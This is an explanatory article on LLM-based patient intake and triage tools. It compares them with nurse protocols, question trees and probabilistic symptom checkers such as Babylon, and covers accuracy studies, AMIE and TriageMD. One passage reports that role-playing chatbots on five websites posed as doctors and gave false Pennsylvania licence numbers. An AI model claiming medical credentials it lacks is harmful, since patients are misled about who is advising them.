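# AI intake tools that route patients to doctors: how they work and how they compare with symptom checkers

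## What is an AI intake tool, and what does it mean to triage a patient?

An AI intake tool is software that interviews a patient in ordinary language and directs them to a level or type of care, such as treatment at home, a primary care doctor, a specialist or an emergency department. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to read and write from large amounts of text. Hospital systems usually put these tools in an app or patient portal, where patients use them before booking an appointment. Nurses on telephone lines and symptom checkers did much of the same sorting earlier and still do. Symptom checkers are older online tools that ask mostly fixed-choice questions.

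KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes how Tammy MacDonald, a Massachusetts woman in her late 40s, used one of these tools after her doctor died suddenly and she could not find another. She called 10 practices near her home. None was taking new patients, though a few offered her an appointment in a year and a half or two years. She was running out of blood pressure medication. Then Mass General Brigham, the state's largest hospital chain, sent her a letter with a link to Care Connect, an app that uses AI from the company K Health. MacDonald downloaded it, requested a telehealth appointment and spent about 10 minutes explaining her reasons to an AI agent in a chat. The software sent a summary of the chat to a primary care doctor, and she thinks she had her video appointment a day or two later.

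The software collected MacDonald's story and passed it on. She had already settled much of the rest by asking for a telehealth appointment. Other patients don't know whether they need a doctor at all, so an intake tool has to do more for them.

### Four separate jobs

An AI intake tool first takes a history, which covers the patient's symptoms, when they began, existing illnesses and current medicines. Some services have announced little more than this for their AI. Tampa General Hospital in Florida plans to open a virtual primary care service with K Health in early 2027, in which the AI gathers history and symptoms before each visit and the hospital's physicians deliver the care (Shryock, 2026, *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps*).

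A tool may also recommend a level of care, called a disposition. K Health's *The Intelligent Front Door*, a marketing page, gives a scripted example of a 4-year-old whose fever reached 102.5°F overnight. The software advises a same-day visit, lists open appointments nearby, books the 6:40 pm slot the parent picks and sends the clinician an intake summary before the visit. In August, Atlantic Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, launched its own version of this product, which connects to the patient's medical record and offers same-day booking.

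The level of care doesn't determine who should give it. Of two people who need an appointment this week, one may need a cardiologist and the other a physiotherapist. Choosing the specialty or hospital department is called specialist routing, and a tool can get it wrong even when it judges the urgency correctly. The App Store listing for *Symptomate*, a symptom checker, describes results with separate items for level of urgency, medical specialization and appointment type.

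Finally, the tool gives the clinician a handoff summary, which is a written account of the interview. At Novant Health, a US hospital system, the AI sends a structured summary to the treating physician before the call, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026). If a user mentions signs of a serious problem, the same platform connects them to a live clinician or schedules a rapid specialty appointment. A tool can write an accurate summary and still route the patient poorly, or vice versa.

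Some tools also suggest diagnoses. Care Connect sends the doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan along with the patient's account. Others produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A differential diagnosis differs from a disposition. A patient whose chest pain most likely comes from a strained muscle may still need an emergency department, because a heart attack is a less likely but possible cause.

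Even a tool that did every job well could leave a patient no better off, because the patient has to follow its advice and the care they then receive has to help. Many people don't follow advice from human doctors either. Each of these products therefore needs separate evidence on four questions: whether it judges urgency correctly, whether it picks the right kind of clinician, whether patients do what it recommends, and whether their health or access to care improves as a result.

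### The word "consultant"

Companies sometimes market these products with the language of medical consultation, and a reader cannot tell from the word "consultation" alone whether a doctor took part. One company is called AI Med Consult. Its founder, Ben Stover, wrote *Why Patient Communication Is Healthcare AI's Next Growth Category* (2026), about winning and retaining patients. Doctronic's *Trusted AI Symptom Checker* advertises more than 11.5 million "consultations" above a description of an AI interview of about nine questions. Further down, the same page uses "doctor consultation" for a 15-minute video call with a physician, which costs $39.

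In Britain, "consultant" has a much narrower meaning: a senior doctor with overall responsibility for the care of patients in hospital. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Consultant surgeon* gives six years as the minimum training in the specialty. The law requires doctors to be on the General Medical Council's Specialist Register before they take up a consultant post in the National Health Service, according to the Royal College of Pathologists' *Specialist registration*. Software is on no such register and holds no medical licence anywhere, even if its output claims otherwise. In White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (2026), a reporter prompted role-playing and companion chatbots on five websites, and all five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Those chatbots were entertainment products, very different from a hospital's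 intake tool, but the state has sued one company in that business over the same kind of claim.

The hospital systems describe their tools more carefully. Atlantic Health says its tool "does not replace physician care", and Helen Ireland, the physician who manages Care Connect, told KFF Health News that doctors still make all decisions about patient care.

### Triage and the scale of urgency

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care and what level of care they need. It does not require a diagnosis. A nurse who sends a man with crushing chest pain to an emergency department has triaged him correctly even if the cause turns out to be a stomach problem.

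Most scales have between three and five levels. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sorted messages that patients had sent to a medical website into four, which are typical:

| Level | What it means | Typical cues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | The patient can manage at home without clinical contact | Mild, routine or self-limited problems; requests for information |
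| Routine visit | A clinician should assess the patient, without urgency | Persistent symptoms, medication renewal, a referral request |
| Urgent review | A clinician should review the case within 24–48 hours | Worsening pain, signs of infection, neurological symptoms that did not start suddenly |
| Emergency | The patient needs emergency evaluation immediately | Severe chest pain, stroke-like symptoms, severe difficulty breathing, an active suicidal plan |

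Neurological symptoms appear in two rows, and much of the difference between the rows is how suddenly the symptoms began. A patient who types "my arm feels weak" hasn't said how suddenly the weakness began, so the tool has to ask. Sudden weakness on one side of the body is a red flag, a symptom or fact that calls for urgent care until somebody has ruled out a dangerous cause.

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more. Under-triage can be fatal, while over-triage causes worry, costs money and fills emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. Few clinicians would weigh the two equally, and researchers set stricter limits on under-triage. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested Personal Health Assistant,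 an intake tool from their own company, Verily. Before the test, they set the acceptable rates at under 5% for under-triage of urgent cases, under 15% for under-triage of cases that needed a non-urgent appointment, and under 30% for over-triage. There is no authoritative consensus on these limits, so they based theirs on guidance and studies in related fields.

### Who decides the right answer

Researchers usually test these tools on vignettes, which are short written accounts of patients, each with an agreed correct answer. Patwardhan and colleagues generated 800 synthetic patients from a published handbook of telephone-triage protocols for nurses, then removed duplicates and two minors, leaving 772. A second program played each patient in conversation with the tool and gave details only in response to the tool's questions.

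A study's reference standard is the answer that counts as correct. It may be a panel's verdict or the diagnosis that later appears in the patient's record. For each Verily case, the researchers assigned five physicians, who did not see the tool's recommendation, and used their most common vote. They settled most ties in favor of the more urgent level.

The "correct" label is therefore less certain than the word suggests. Of the 770 cases that received a usable verdict, all five physicians agreed on 409. They were unanimous on 312 of the 406 urgent cases but on only 5 of the 59 labelled self-care. Zhou and Li had similar trouble with a different method. An LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first labelled 300 messages using a written guideline that had been revised six times. Two researchers then reviewed the labels and changed 114 of them.

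This disagreement affects how to interpret error rates. Verily's tool under-triaged 28 of the 406 urgent cases, or 6.9%, which was over the limit. Only 3 of those 28 came from the 312 cases on which the physicians were unanimous. The other 25 came from the remaining 94, a miss rate of about 27%. The tool's errors may be more excusable because most were on cases where doctors also differed, but borderline patients are a large part of the reason for having triage, since obvious cases need little help.

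The same study also shows that the tool could name a plausible illness and send the patient to the wrong level of care in the same reply. It listed possible conditions only for the 377 patients it did not send for immediate care, a group that includes every patient it under-triaged. For 376 of the 377, most of the reviewing physicians found at least one clinically appropriate condition on the list. They were looking at the tool's list when they judged it, which makes agreement easier.

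### Why a high accuracy score can hide missed emergencies

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a tool detects emergencies. Sensitivity is the share of patients with emergencies whom it sends to emergency care. Specificity is the share of patients without emergencies whom it does not send there.

In an invented example, 1,000 people use a tool, and 20 of them have an emergency. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 18 of the 20 emergencies and misses 2. Its specificity is 85%, so it also sends 15% of the 980 people without an emergency, or 147 people, to emergency care.

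| | Tool sends to emergency care | Tool directs elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an emergency | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Has no emergency | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 165 emergency alerts are correct, about 11%. The alerts still have some value, because a person who gets one has roughly a one in nine chance of having an emergency, compared with one in fifty before the interview. But about eight of every nine people who follow the alert will make an unnecessary trip.

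Overall accuracy, the share of all recommendations that are right, is 851 in 1,000, or 85%. A tool that never sent anybody to emergency care would be right about 980 people and wrong about 20, so its accuracy would be 98% even though it missed every emergency. Accuracy can also mislead on real test sets. Zhou and Li searched for messages with emergency keywords, but still ended with only 26 emergencies among their 300 messages. A model that mislabelled all 26 and got everything else right would score 91%, so Zhou and Li also report emergency recall (another name for sensitivity) and count under-triage separately.

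The mix of cases affects the results just as much. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 users have an emergency and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It now catches 450 emergencies, misses 50, up from 2, and sends 75 people without one to emergency care. About 86% of its alerts are right, up from 11%.

Researchers often include a high share of urgent cases in their test sets, because a set with few emergencies gives an unreliable estimate of how many the tool misses. In the Verily set, 53% of the cases were urgent. The tool recommended immediate care for 395 patients and the physicians agreed in 378 of those cases, so 96% of its alerts were right. Its sensitivity works out to 93% and its specificity to 95%. If those rates held among 1,000 users of whom 20 were urgent, the tool would send about 19 of the 20 for immediate care along with about 46 others, and about 29% of its alerts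 would be right.

Even that figure assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across different kinds of patients, which is probably false. All 17 of the tool's false alarms were for people who needed a non-urgent appointment; it sent none of the 59 self-care patients for immediate care. The tool would therefore raise fewer false alarms than calculated among people with mostly trivial complaints, and it would miss more emergencies if they looked more like the 94 disputed cases than the 312 clear ones.

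## How did symptom checkers and nurse telephone lines triage patients before large language models?

Before large language models, remote triage relied on questions that clinicians had written in advance. A nurse read them to a caller, a website displayed them in a fixed order, or a program calculated which one to ask next. These methods differ most with patients whose account of the problem is misleading. For example, a 58-year-old man might report "indigestion" that started this morning. He probably has indigestion, but a heart attack can also feel like discomfort in the upper abdomen, and he is old enough for that to be a real possibility.

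### Nurses with a protocol

Most telephone nurses in the United States work from the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, triage rules written by the doctors Barton Schmitt and David Thompson. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, report that 95% of the country's nurse call centers use the protocols and that they have guided more than 200 million encounters. The rules direct callers to 911, an emergency room, an urgent care center or a primary care doctor.

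A protocol can work as a checklist that runs from the most dangerous possibility to the least. Naved and Luo describe an online product, based on Schmitt's rules, in which the patient rules out one entry at a time. The first entry he can't rule out determines the level of care. An invented list for abdominal discomfort might start with fainting, continue with pain that spreads to the arm or jaw, and end with mild heartburn after meals.

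*Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation* describes the software that nurses at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota used for 65,705 calls in 2011. The nurse first had to choose from 140 algorithms, generally one per symptom, and started with the most urgent symptom if the caller had several. The software then displayed questions in groups, using the answers to each group to select the next, until it reached a disposition. Some algorithms contained several hundred questions.

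The man with indigestion could easily end up on the wrong list. A nurse can ask him what he means by the word, notice that he is short of breath, and switch to the chest pain algorithm. Naved and Luo point out that when hospitals automated the protocols, patients gained speed and convenience but lost a professional who could clarify and interpret their answers. Nurses also make mistakes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of malpractice claims about calls to Sweden's 1177 helpline, which found that the main causes of error were failing to follow the decision support and failing to listen to the caller.

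### Fixed question trees

England's NHS 111 telephone line, which opened in 2011, leaves less to the judgement of the person answering. Most of its staff are health advisers without clinical training. They follow a system called NHS Pathways and can bring in a clinician, usually a paramedic or nurse, for complex cases, according to *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* describes the system as a series of linked algorithms, each for a symptom such as chest pain or headache. The adviser asks questions until an answer means that a condition can't safely be ruled out, then tells the caller what kind of care they need and how soon. Since 2017, patients have also been able to answer the questions themselves on NHS 111 online.

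An invented tree, much shorter than a real one, might take the man through these steps:

| Question | His answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main problem? | Indigestion | The stomach questions open |
| Have you vomited blood? | No | Next question |
| Do you have chest pain? | No, because he feels it lower down | Next question |
| Does the discomfort spread to your arm, neck or jaw? | His left arm aches, but he was digging the garden yesterday | "Yes" leads to an ambulance, "no" to the next question |
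| Does it get worse after meals? | Yes | Advice to see a pharmacist |

The decision tree has no place to record that the man has been digging in the garden. If he decides that digging explains the ache and clicks "no", he is sent to a pharmacist instead of getting an ambulance, and no later question covers the arm. A simple tree also can't combine weak signs. An aching arm and slightly clammy skin may each fall short of a "yes" even though together they are worrying. Designers can make any one of these signs enough to trigger an ambulance, but then many people who only have indigestion will get one.

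One advantage of trees is that the same answers always produce the same advice, and anyone can trace which rule produced it. Trees also work at large scale. Patients completed 661,987 sessions on NHS 111 online in April 2024, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. About 21% ended with an ambulance or emergency treatment, 43% with primary care and 8% with self-care. These shares don't show how much over-triage there was, because the service is meant for people who think their problem is urgent.

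### Engines that calculate probabilities

Some symptom checkers, including Ada, Infermedica's Symptomate and the one from the London company Babylon, calculate the probability of each disease and update it after every answer. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) describes Babylon's engine as a Bayesian network, a map of probabilities linking risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. Each disease's starting probability, or prior, came mainly from data on how common the disease is. Medical experts estimated how often each disease causes each symptom.

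Babylon's engineers assumed that each disease causes a symptom independently of the others, which reduced the number of estimates the experts had to make. If ten diseases can cause sweating, a patient may have any of 1,024 combinations of them, too many for the experts to estimate separately. With the assumption, about ten estimates were enough.

To see how the updating works, suppose that 5% of men like the one with indigestion are having a heart attack. The odds are then 5 to 95. A likelihood ratio shows how many times more common a finding is among people with the disease than among people without it. Suppose the ratio is 4 for sweating and 3 for an aching left arm. The engine multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

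| What the engine has to go on | Odds of a heart attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and "indigestion" | 5 to 95 | 5% |
| He is sweating (ratio of 4) | 20 to 95 | 17% |
| His left arm aches (ratio of 3) | 60 to 95 | 39% |

Neither finding is conclusive, but together they raise the probability of a heart attack almost eightfold. If he had denied the arm pain, the engine would have multiplied by a number below 1, lowering the probability. The multiplication is valid only if sweating and arm pain occur independently of each other, both among people with heart attacks and among people without them. If the two tend to occur together, the engine counts some of the same evidence twice and 39% is too high.

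The same probabilities guide the choice of interview questions. Babylon's engine generated the questions whose answers would do most to confirm or rule out the diseases under consideration, and Ada's works in a similar way. These interviews are longer, averaging 29.2 questions, compared with 17.5 for rule-based tools, according to Naved and Luo.

To turn disease probabilities into advice, Babylon's engine compared the expected harm of six possible recommendations, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. For each recommendation, it multiplied the probability of every disease by the harm a patient with that disease would suffer under that advice, and added up the results. It then added a penalty that was larger for more urgent recommendations, to discourage over-triage.

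Suppose, on an invented scale, that staying at home with a heart attack does 100 units of harm and going to an emergency department with one does 5. Every emergency visit also adds a penalty of 10. For the man at 39%, staying at home scores 39 and the emergency department about 12, so the engine sends him to hospital even though he probably isn't having a heart attack. At 5%, staying at home scores 5 and the emergency department just over 10, so he stays at home. The advice changes at a probability of about 10.5%. If the company doubled the penalty to 20, the threshold would rise to about 21%, and a man who had reported only the sweating would stay at home. The balance between missed emergencies and wasted trips therefore depends on a number that patients never see. Babylon also added fixed rules, in effect a small question tree, that overrode the calculation for certain combinations of red-flag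 symptoms.

Even a well-tuned engine can use only what its designers included. Babylon's 2018 version did not cover skin conditions, pregnancy or children. Its users began by searching a standard list of symptom descriptions, according to *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?*. If the man says that this feels nothing like his usual indigestion, a nurse would take that seriously, but an engine can't use it unless its designers included a matching entry.

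Symptom checkers are known to be weak at triaging heart attack patients with atypical symptoms. In *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024) entered the symptoms of 100 consecutive heart attack patients, taken from a specialist hospital's records, into eight symptom checkers. The seven that gave triage advice recommended urgent treatment in 83% of cases on average, and the worst of them in 55%. The average was 88% for the 84 patients with typical symptoms but 53% for the 16 with atypical symptoms. It was 34% for the women in the atypical group, but there were only five of them, so that figure is very uncertain. Every patient in the study was having a heart attack, so a tool that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 100%.

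### The 2015 audit and its repeat

The best-known test of symptom checkers, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, BMJ, 2015), ran 45 vignettes through 23 free tools. A third of the vignettes called for emergency care, a third for non-emergency care and a third for self-care only. The tools put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in their top 20 in 58%. In a later study by the same group, doctors put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time on nearly the same cases, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*.

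Symptom checkers gave the right triage advice in 57% of evaluations. They were right in 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases and 33% of self-care cases. Semigran and colleagues concluded that the tools were generally risk averse. Individual tools scored between 33% and 78%. A tool that sent all 45 patients to emergency care would score 33%, and iTriage did advise emergency care every time. *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (Medical Xpress, 2015), a Harvard account of the audit, described the tools more favorably, as roughly equivalent to the telephone lines of primary care practices.

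Five years later, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, put the same 45 vignettes through 22 tools. Median triage accuracy was 55.8%, against 59.1% in 2015. That looks like stagnation, but the errors had changed. These are the shares of correct advice from the tools in each year that were able to recommend self-care:

| Level of care needed | 2015 (11 tools) | 2020 (17 tools) |
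|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergency | 58% | 72% |
| Self-care | 46% | 46% |

The newer tools sent 3% of self-care cases to emergency care, down from 18%, but they were less safe because they missed more than 40% of emergencies. Across all the tools, median sensitivity for emergencies fell from 86% to 52%, while median specificity rose from 82% to 93%.

Some of the change may come from differences in how the tools were tested. Only eight tools were in both samples, and one research assistant entered all the cases in 2020. For three tools, Schmieding and colleagues scored the advice attached to the first diagnosis, whereas the 2015 audit had used the most urgent advice on the list. But they found a similar pattern in data from a separate 2020 Australian audit, in which the median tool identified 62% of emergencies.

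Schmieding and colleagues also compared the tools with laypeople who had judged the same vignettes. The median layperson recognized 73% of the emergencies, more than the median tool did. Four of the 22 tools beat the median layperson at deciding who needed emergency care, and five did so at deciding who needed professional care at all, but no tool did both. Even when tools listed the right condition first, they recommended the wrong level of care 38% of the time.

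Results on other test sets have ranged from similar to much better. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, wrote 50 new vignettes, and the tools they tested gave appropriate triage advice in 57.7% of evaluations. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a 2022 review of ten studies, found triage accuracy between 48.8% and 90.1%. Some tools scored very differently from one study to the next, as Ilicki and colleagues note, so much of that range probably comes from differences between the tests.

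### Babylon's claims and collapse

Babylon claimed much better results for its symptom checker than these audits suggest. In an early company test on 102 vignettes, the checker scored 90.2% for accuracy and 100% for safety, according to IE University's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*. In 2018 the company announced that its new system was "on-par with human doctors" at diagnosis and had scored 81% on questions from the exam for British general practitioners (GPs).

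*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested Babylon's software against seven doctors. Other GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played patients from 100 vignettes, and the seven doctors and the software each took a history. One independent doctor then set a range of acceptable triage advice for each case. Advice was "appropriate" if it fell within that range and "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the least urgent advice in the range, so excessive caution counted as safe.

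Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, published a detailed critique within days. The vignettes covered only conditions that the system already modelled, Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, objected, and Babylon had done no statistical testing. One participant, Doctor B, had also done much worse than the others while seeing more cases. Without Doctor B, the humans beat Babylon on every measure of diagnosis. The same recalculation can be done for triage:

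| | Babylon | Seven doctors | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the correct condition | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of listed conditions that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

The triage result matters more for a symptom checker, and Doctor B makes little difference to it. The lack of statistics is a bigger problem. Babylon gave unsafe advice in 3 of 100 cases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, a range that includes the doctors' 6.9%. The score also depended on who set the range of acceptable advice. When a Babylon GP set it instead, only 74% of the software's advice was appropriate, compared with 83.5% of the doctors'.

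The exam claim was weaker still. Razzaki and colleagues used 15 questions from one part of the exam and 36 cases from another, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the software's top three. The software got 13 of the 15 (87%) and 27 of the 36 (75%). Those percentages average 81%, but 40 correct answers out of 51 is 78%. Razzaki and colleagues warned that the result did not show that the system could pass the full exam.

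Coiera and two colleagues repeated the criticism in a letter to the *Lancet*, writing that the study offered no "convincing evidence" that the system could perform better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might perform significantly worse. Babylon replied that it had never meant to claim superiority in natural settings, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018). That seems inconsistent with the 2018 abstract, which called the system's triage advice safer than doctors' on average, though only in the experiment. When Baker and colleagues published the study in a journal two years later, their abstract said "comparable" instead of "safer". Babylon also tried to silence critics through legal action, and British regulators reprimanded it for misleading advertising, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019).

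David Watkins, a cancer specialist in the National Health Service, spent three years posting examples of mistakes by Babylon's chatbot. For a fictitious 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain, it suggested gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining) or a sickle cell crisis, MedCity News reported. The company called Watkins a "troll". In a Financial Times test, according to Medical Brief, the chatbot linked sudden chest pain and heavy sweating in an obese 66-year-old smoker to a panic attack and did not mention a heart attack. These hand-picked cases don't show how often the chatbot failed, but they involved textbook red flags of the kind Babylon's fixed rules were supposed to catch. Britain's medical devices regulator said it had "concerns" about the software, The Independent reported.

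Babylon kept winning contracts for a while. In 2022 its agreement with an NHS trust in Wolverhampton ended eight years early, after only 5,000 people had registered, according to LSE. Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023) reported that the company's British holding company and the division that owned the symptom checker went into administration, a form of insolvency, in August 2023. The collapse was a business failure and is little evidence of how accurate the symptom checker was, which nobody outside the company had established by then.

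### Cases that nurses had triaged wrongly

More recent results look better. Ilicki and colleagues tested a rule-based symptom checker that most Swedish regions now use alongside the 1177 helpline. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have, and the researchers collected 146 reports from 2010 to 2021 that involved triage errors. They turned 69 of these into vignettes. Seven physicians who had not worked on the tool then entered each vignette as if they were the patient. In the 390 trials that the researchers kept, the tool's accuracy was 91% and its safety was 94%.

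A result counted as accurate if it exactly matched the urgency level in Sweden's national telephone guidelines. It counted as safe if it matched that level or was more urgent, so the safety figure includes every case of over-triage. It doesn't measure whether anyone came to harm. About three-quarters of the trials belonged to the most urgent of the five levels, so a tool that told every patient to seek care immediately would have scored about 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety.

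The study was not independent. The paper's main affiliation is Platform24 Healthcare, a Stockholm company that sells digital triage software, and three of its four authors decided which guideline level was correct for each case. The tool's rules come from the same guidelines, so the study largely tests whether the software follows the guidelines it was built on. That result is still useful because nurses had the same guidelines and sometimes failed to follow them. But the study included only cases that a person had got wrong, so it can't show that the tool is better than nurses overall. The tool may get other cases wrong that nurses get right.

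All 25 under-triaged trials came from four vignettes. In two of them, the tool omitted a necessary question because of gaps in its content. The other two described children who were unusually thirsty or passing a lot of urine, which can be signs of diabetes. The guidelines call for an assessment within a few hours, but the designers had deliberately relaxed this to 24 hours for children without other warning signs such as vomiting or confusion. Because the seven physicians repeated the same cases, the 390 trials provide much less information than 390 different patients would.

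The researchers also left out the hardest cases. Before testing, they excluded 77 of the 146 cases, mostly because the reports lacked detail and partly because some symptoms were extremely atypical, such as a headache in a patient who turned out to have had a heart attack. After testing, they dropped five vignettes that were too vague to have one right answer. One described a 26-year-old woman with a cough and a chest that "feels heavy", for whom the urgency depended on how breathless she was. They also dropped 58 trials because the physicians had left out symptoms or added new ones. In one, the physician reported sudden weakness in a patient's arm when the vignette mentioned only pain and swelling. The tool raised the urgency to the highest level, which was appropriate for the symptoms entered but wrong for the patient in the vignette.

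## How does a conversational AI intake tool question a patient and decide where to send them?

A tool built on an LLM can handle answers that its designers never anticipated. If the man with indigestion types that his left arm aches but that he was digging the garden yesterday, the model can ask whether the ache began with the digging or with the indigestion. A fixed tree would have made him choose "yes" or "no". But without a tree, the tool needs another way to decide which question to ask next, when to stop, and which answers mean he should go to hospital. Designers can leave these decisions to the model or build a structure around it that makes some of them.

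### AMIE and its list of gaps

Google has published a fairly full description of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that leaves most of these decisions to the model. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice used in 2025, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version ran on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose LLM, with no extra medical training. It interviewed patients according to prompts, or written instructions, which the researchers revised after clinician feedback and trial conversations with AI-simulated patients.

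AMIE moves through five phases, each with its own prompts:

| Phase | What AMIE does |
|---|---|
| Intake | Opens the conversation and asks for basic details and the main complaint |
| History taking | Asks about symptoms and relevant history, choosing questions to suit the diagnoses under consideration |
| Diagnostic validation | Asks questions that separate the remaining possibilities, then summarizes the patient's account and invites corrections |
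| Delivering an assessment | Presents possible diagnoses and next steps for the patient to discuss with a clinician |
| Wrap-up | Checks that the patient has understood, answers questions and sometimes revises the assessment |

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier version with three phases: history taking, diagnosis and management, and follow-up questions. The clinic version has a separate validation phase, which ends with a summary so that the patient can correct a misunderstanding before any advice is based on it.

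Throughout the conversation, AMIE updates an internal state with four parts: a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of information gaps and a draft management plan. The gaps drive the questions. The model looks for a missing fact that would help to tell the possible conditions apart, and asks for it. In an invented interview with the man, the state might change like this:

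| What he has said | Working differential | Main gap | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is 58 and has had indigestion since this morning | Acid reflux, inflamed stomach lining, heart attack | Whether he has felt this before | How does it compare with your usual indigestion? |
| It feels nothing like his usual indigestion | Heart attack, gallstones, acid reflux | Other signs of a heart attack | Have you noticed anything else, such as pain in another place? |
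| His left arm aches, but he was digging yesterday | Heart attack, or reflux plus a strained muscle | Whether digging explains the ache, and whether he is sweating | Did the ache start yesterday or this morning, and have you been sweating? |
| The ache started this morning, and he feels clammy | Heart attack | None that would change the advice | None |

Unlike Babylon's engine, AMIE can use the remark in the second row even if its designers never anticipated it. Babylon's engine calculated the probability of each diagnosis, whereas AMIE's model just writes a probability next to each one, so a condition it rates at 80% won't necessarily be present 80% of the time.

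Brodeur and colleagues found good reason to distrust AMIE's stated confidence. They compared the 55 conversations in which AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right with the 43 others that they analyzed. Its confidence rose during the conversation in both groups. In the successful conversations, its list of possible diagnoses was more accurate from the first exchange and improved with further questions. In the others, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Another Gemini model graded the accuracy at each turn, so those grades are less reliable than the judgments of the final diagnoses, which doctors made.

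Any design that derives its questions from its own differential has this weakness. If a heart attack is not on the list, nothing prompts the tool to ask about the man's arm, and its rising confidence doesn't show that anything is missing. One protection is to make the tool ask a few red-flag questions regardless of its differential.

The clinic study didn't test whether AMIE can decide where to send a patient, because staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care and every participant had an appointment. Brodeur and colleagues write that AMIE has been trained to suggest an emergency visit when a patient needs one, but that need didn't arise in the study.

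Outsiders can't check that part of the design either. Google has not released AMIE's code or prompts, mainly because of the risk that people would use the system without supervision, so the exact instructions for ranking gaps, ending the history and advising emergency care are not public. A hospital that buys a commercial tool needs these details from the company, along with the name and version of the underlying model, which can change without any visible sign. After 50 conversations, AMIE's researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long, and they expected only a minimal loss of quality.

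### Making the model follow flowcharts

A designer who doesn't trust an LLM to choose the questions can have the tool follow flowcharts instead. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) converted 100 flowcharts from a 2011 family guide by the American Medical Association into a form software can follow. Together, the charts contain 930 yes-or-no questions and lead to advice such as self-care, a primary care appointment or emergency evaluation. The system, TriageMD, divides the work among three "agents", each using an LLM with its own narrow instructions.

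To choose the chart, the retrieval agent converts the patient's age, sex and opening statement into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then finds the ten chart descriptions with the most similar numbers. An LLM picks one of the ten. If none fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention directly.

The decision agent then records whether each answer is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether it means yes or no, and whether the patient sounds uncertain. The system moves along the chart only after a definite yes or no. If the patient says "maybe", it asks for confirmation, and if the patient changes the subject, it repeats the question. The chat agent writes the messages and has instructions to add nothing to the chart's content.

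Liu and colleagues tested the system on text that four LLMs wrote while playing patients. The search for similar descriptions put the correct chart among its top three for 95.29% of opening statements. The retrieval agent, which has to pick one chart for the patient to follow, was correct 84.66% of the time. Some errors were near misses, such as choosing the chart for heavy periods instead of the one for painful periods. Others could be dangerous, as when a simulated 12-year-old girl described a strange, uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her anxious, and the agent chose the anxiety chart over the one for chest pain.

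Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients the top three charts as well as the agent's choice. That would help someone who can see which chart fits, but a man convinced he has indigestion would probably choose one about his stomach.

The patient could have trouble even if the agent made no mistake. The chest pain chart covers pain between the neck and the bottom of the rib cage, and the abdominal pain chart covers pain from there to the groin. The chest chart includes questions about whether the pain is pressing or crushing, or spreads to places such as the jaw, neck or arms. The abdominal chart begins with a question about whether he has had similar episodes that come and go. If he feels the discomfort just below his ribs, the abdominal chart is the correct one by definition, and he might never reach a question about his arm.

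The system did much better at following a chart once it had one. It handled 99.10% of answers acceptably in a test with 37,200 answers from each of the four LLMs. Liu and colleagues counted an error only if the system moved on when it shouldn't have or mistook an irrelevant answer for a relevant one. When a simulated patient leaned toward yes or no but sounded unsure, the system marked the answer as uncertain about 76% of the time and did not move on. This is safe, but a real patient might get tired of confirming every answer.

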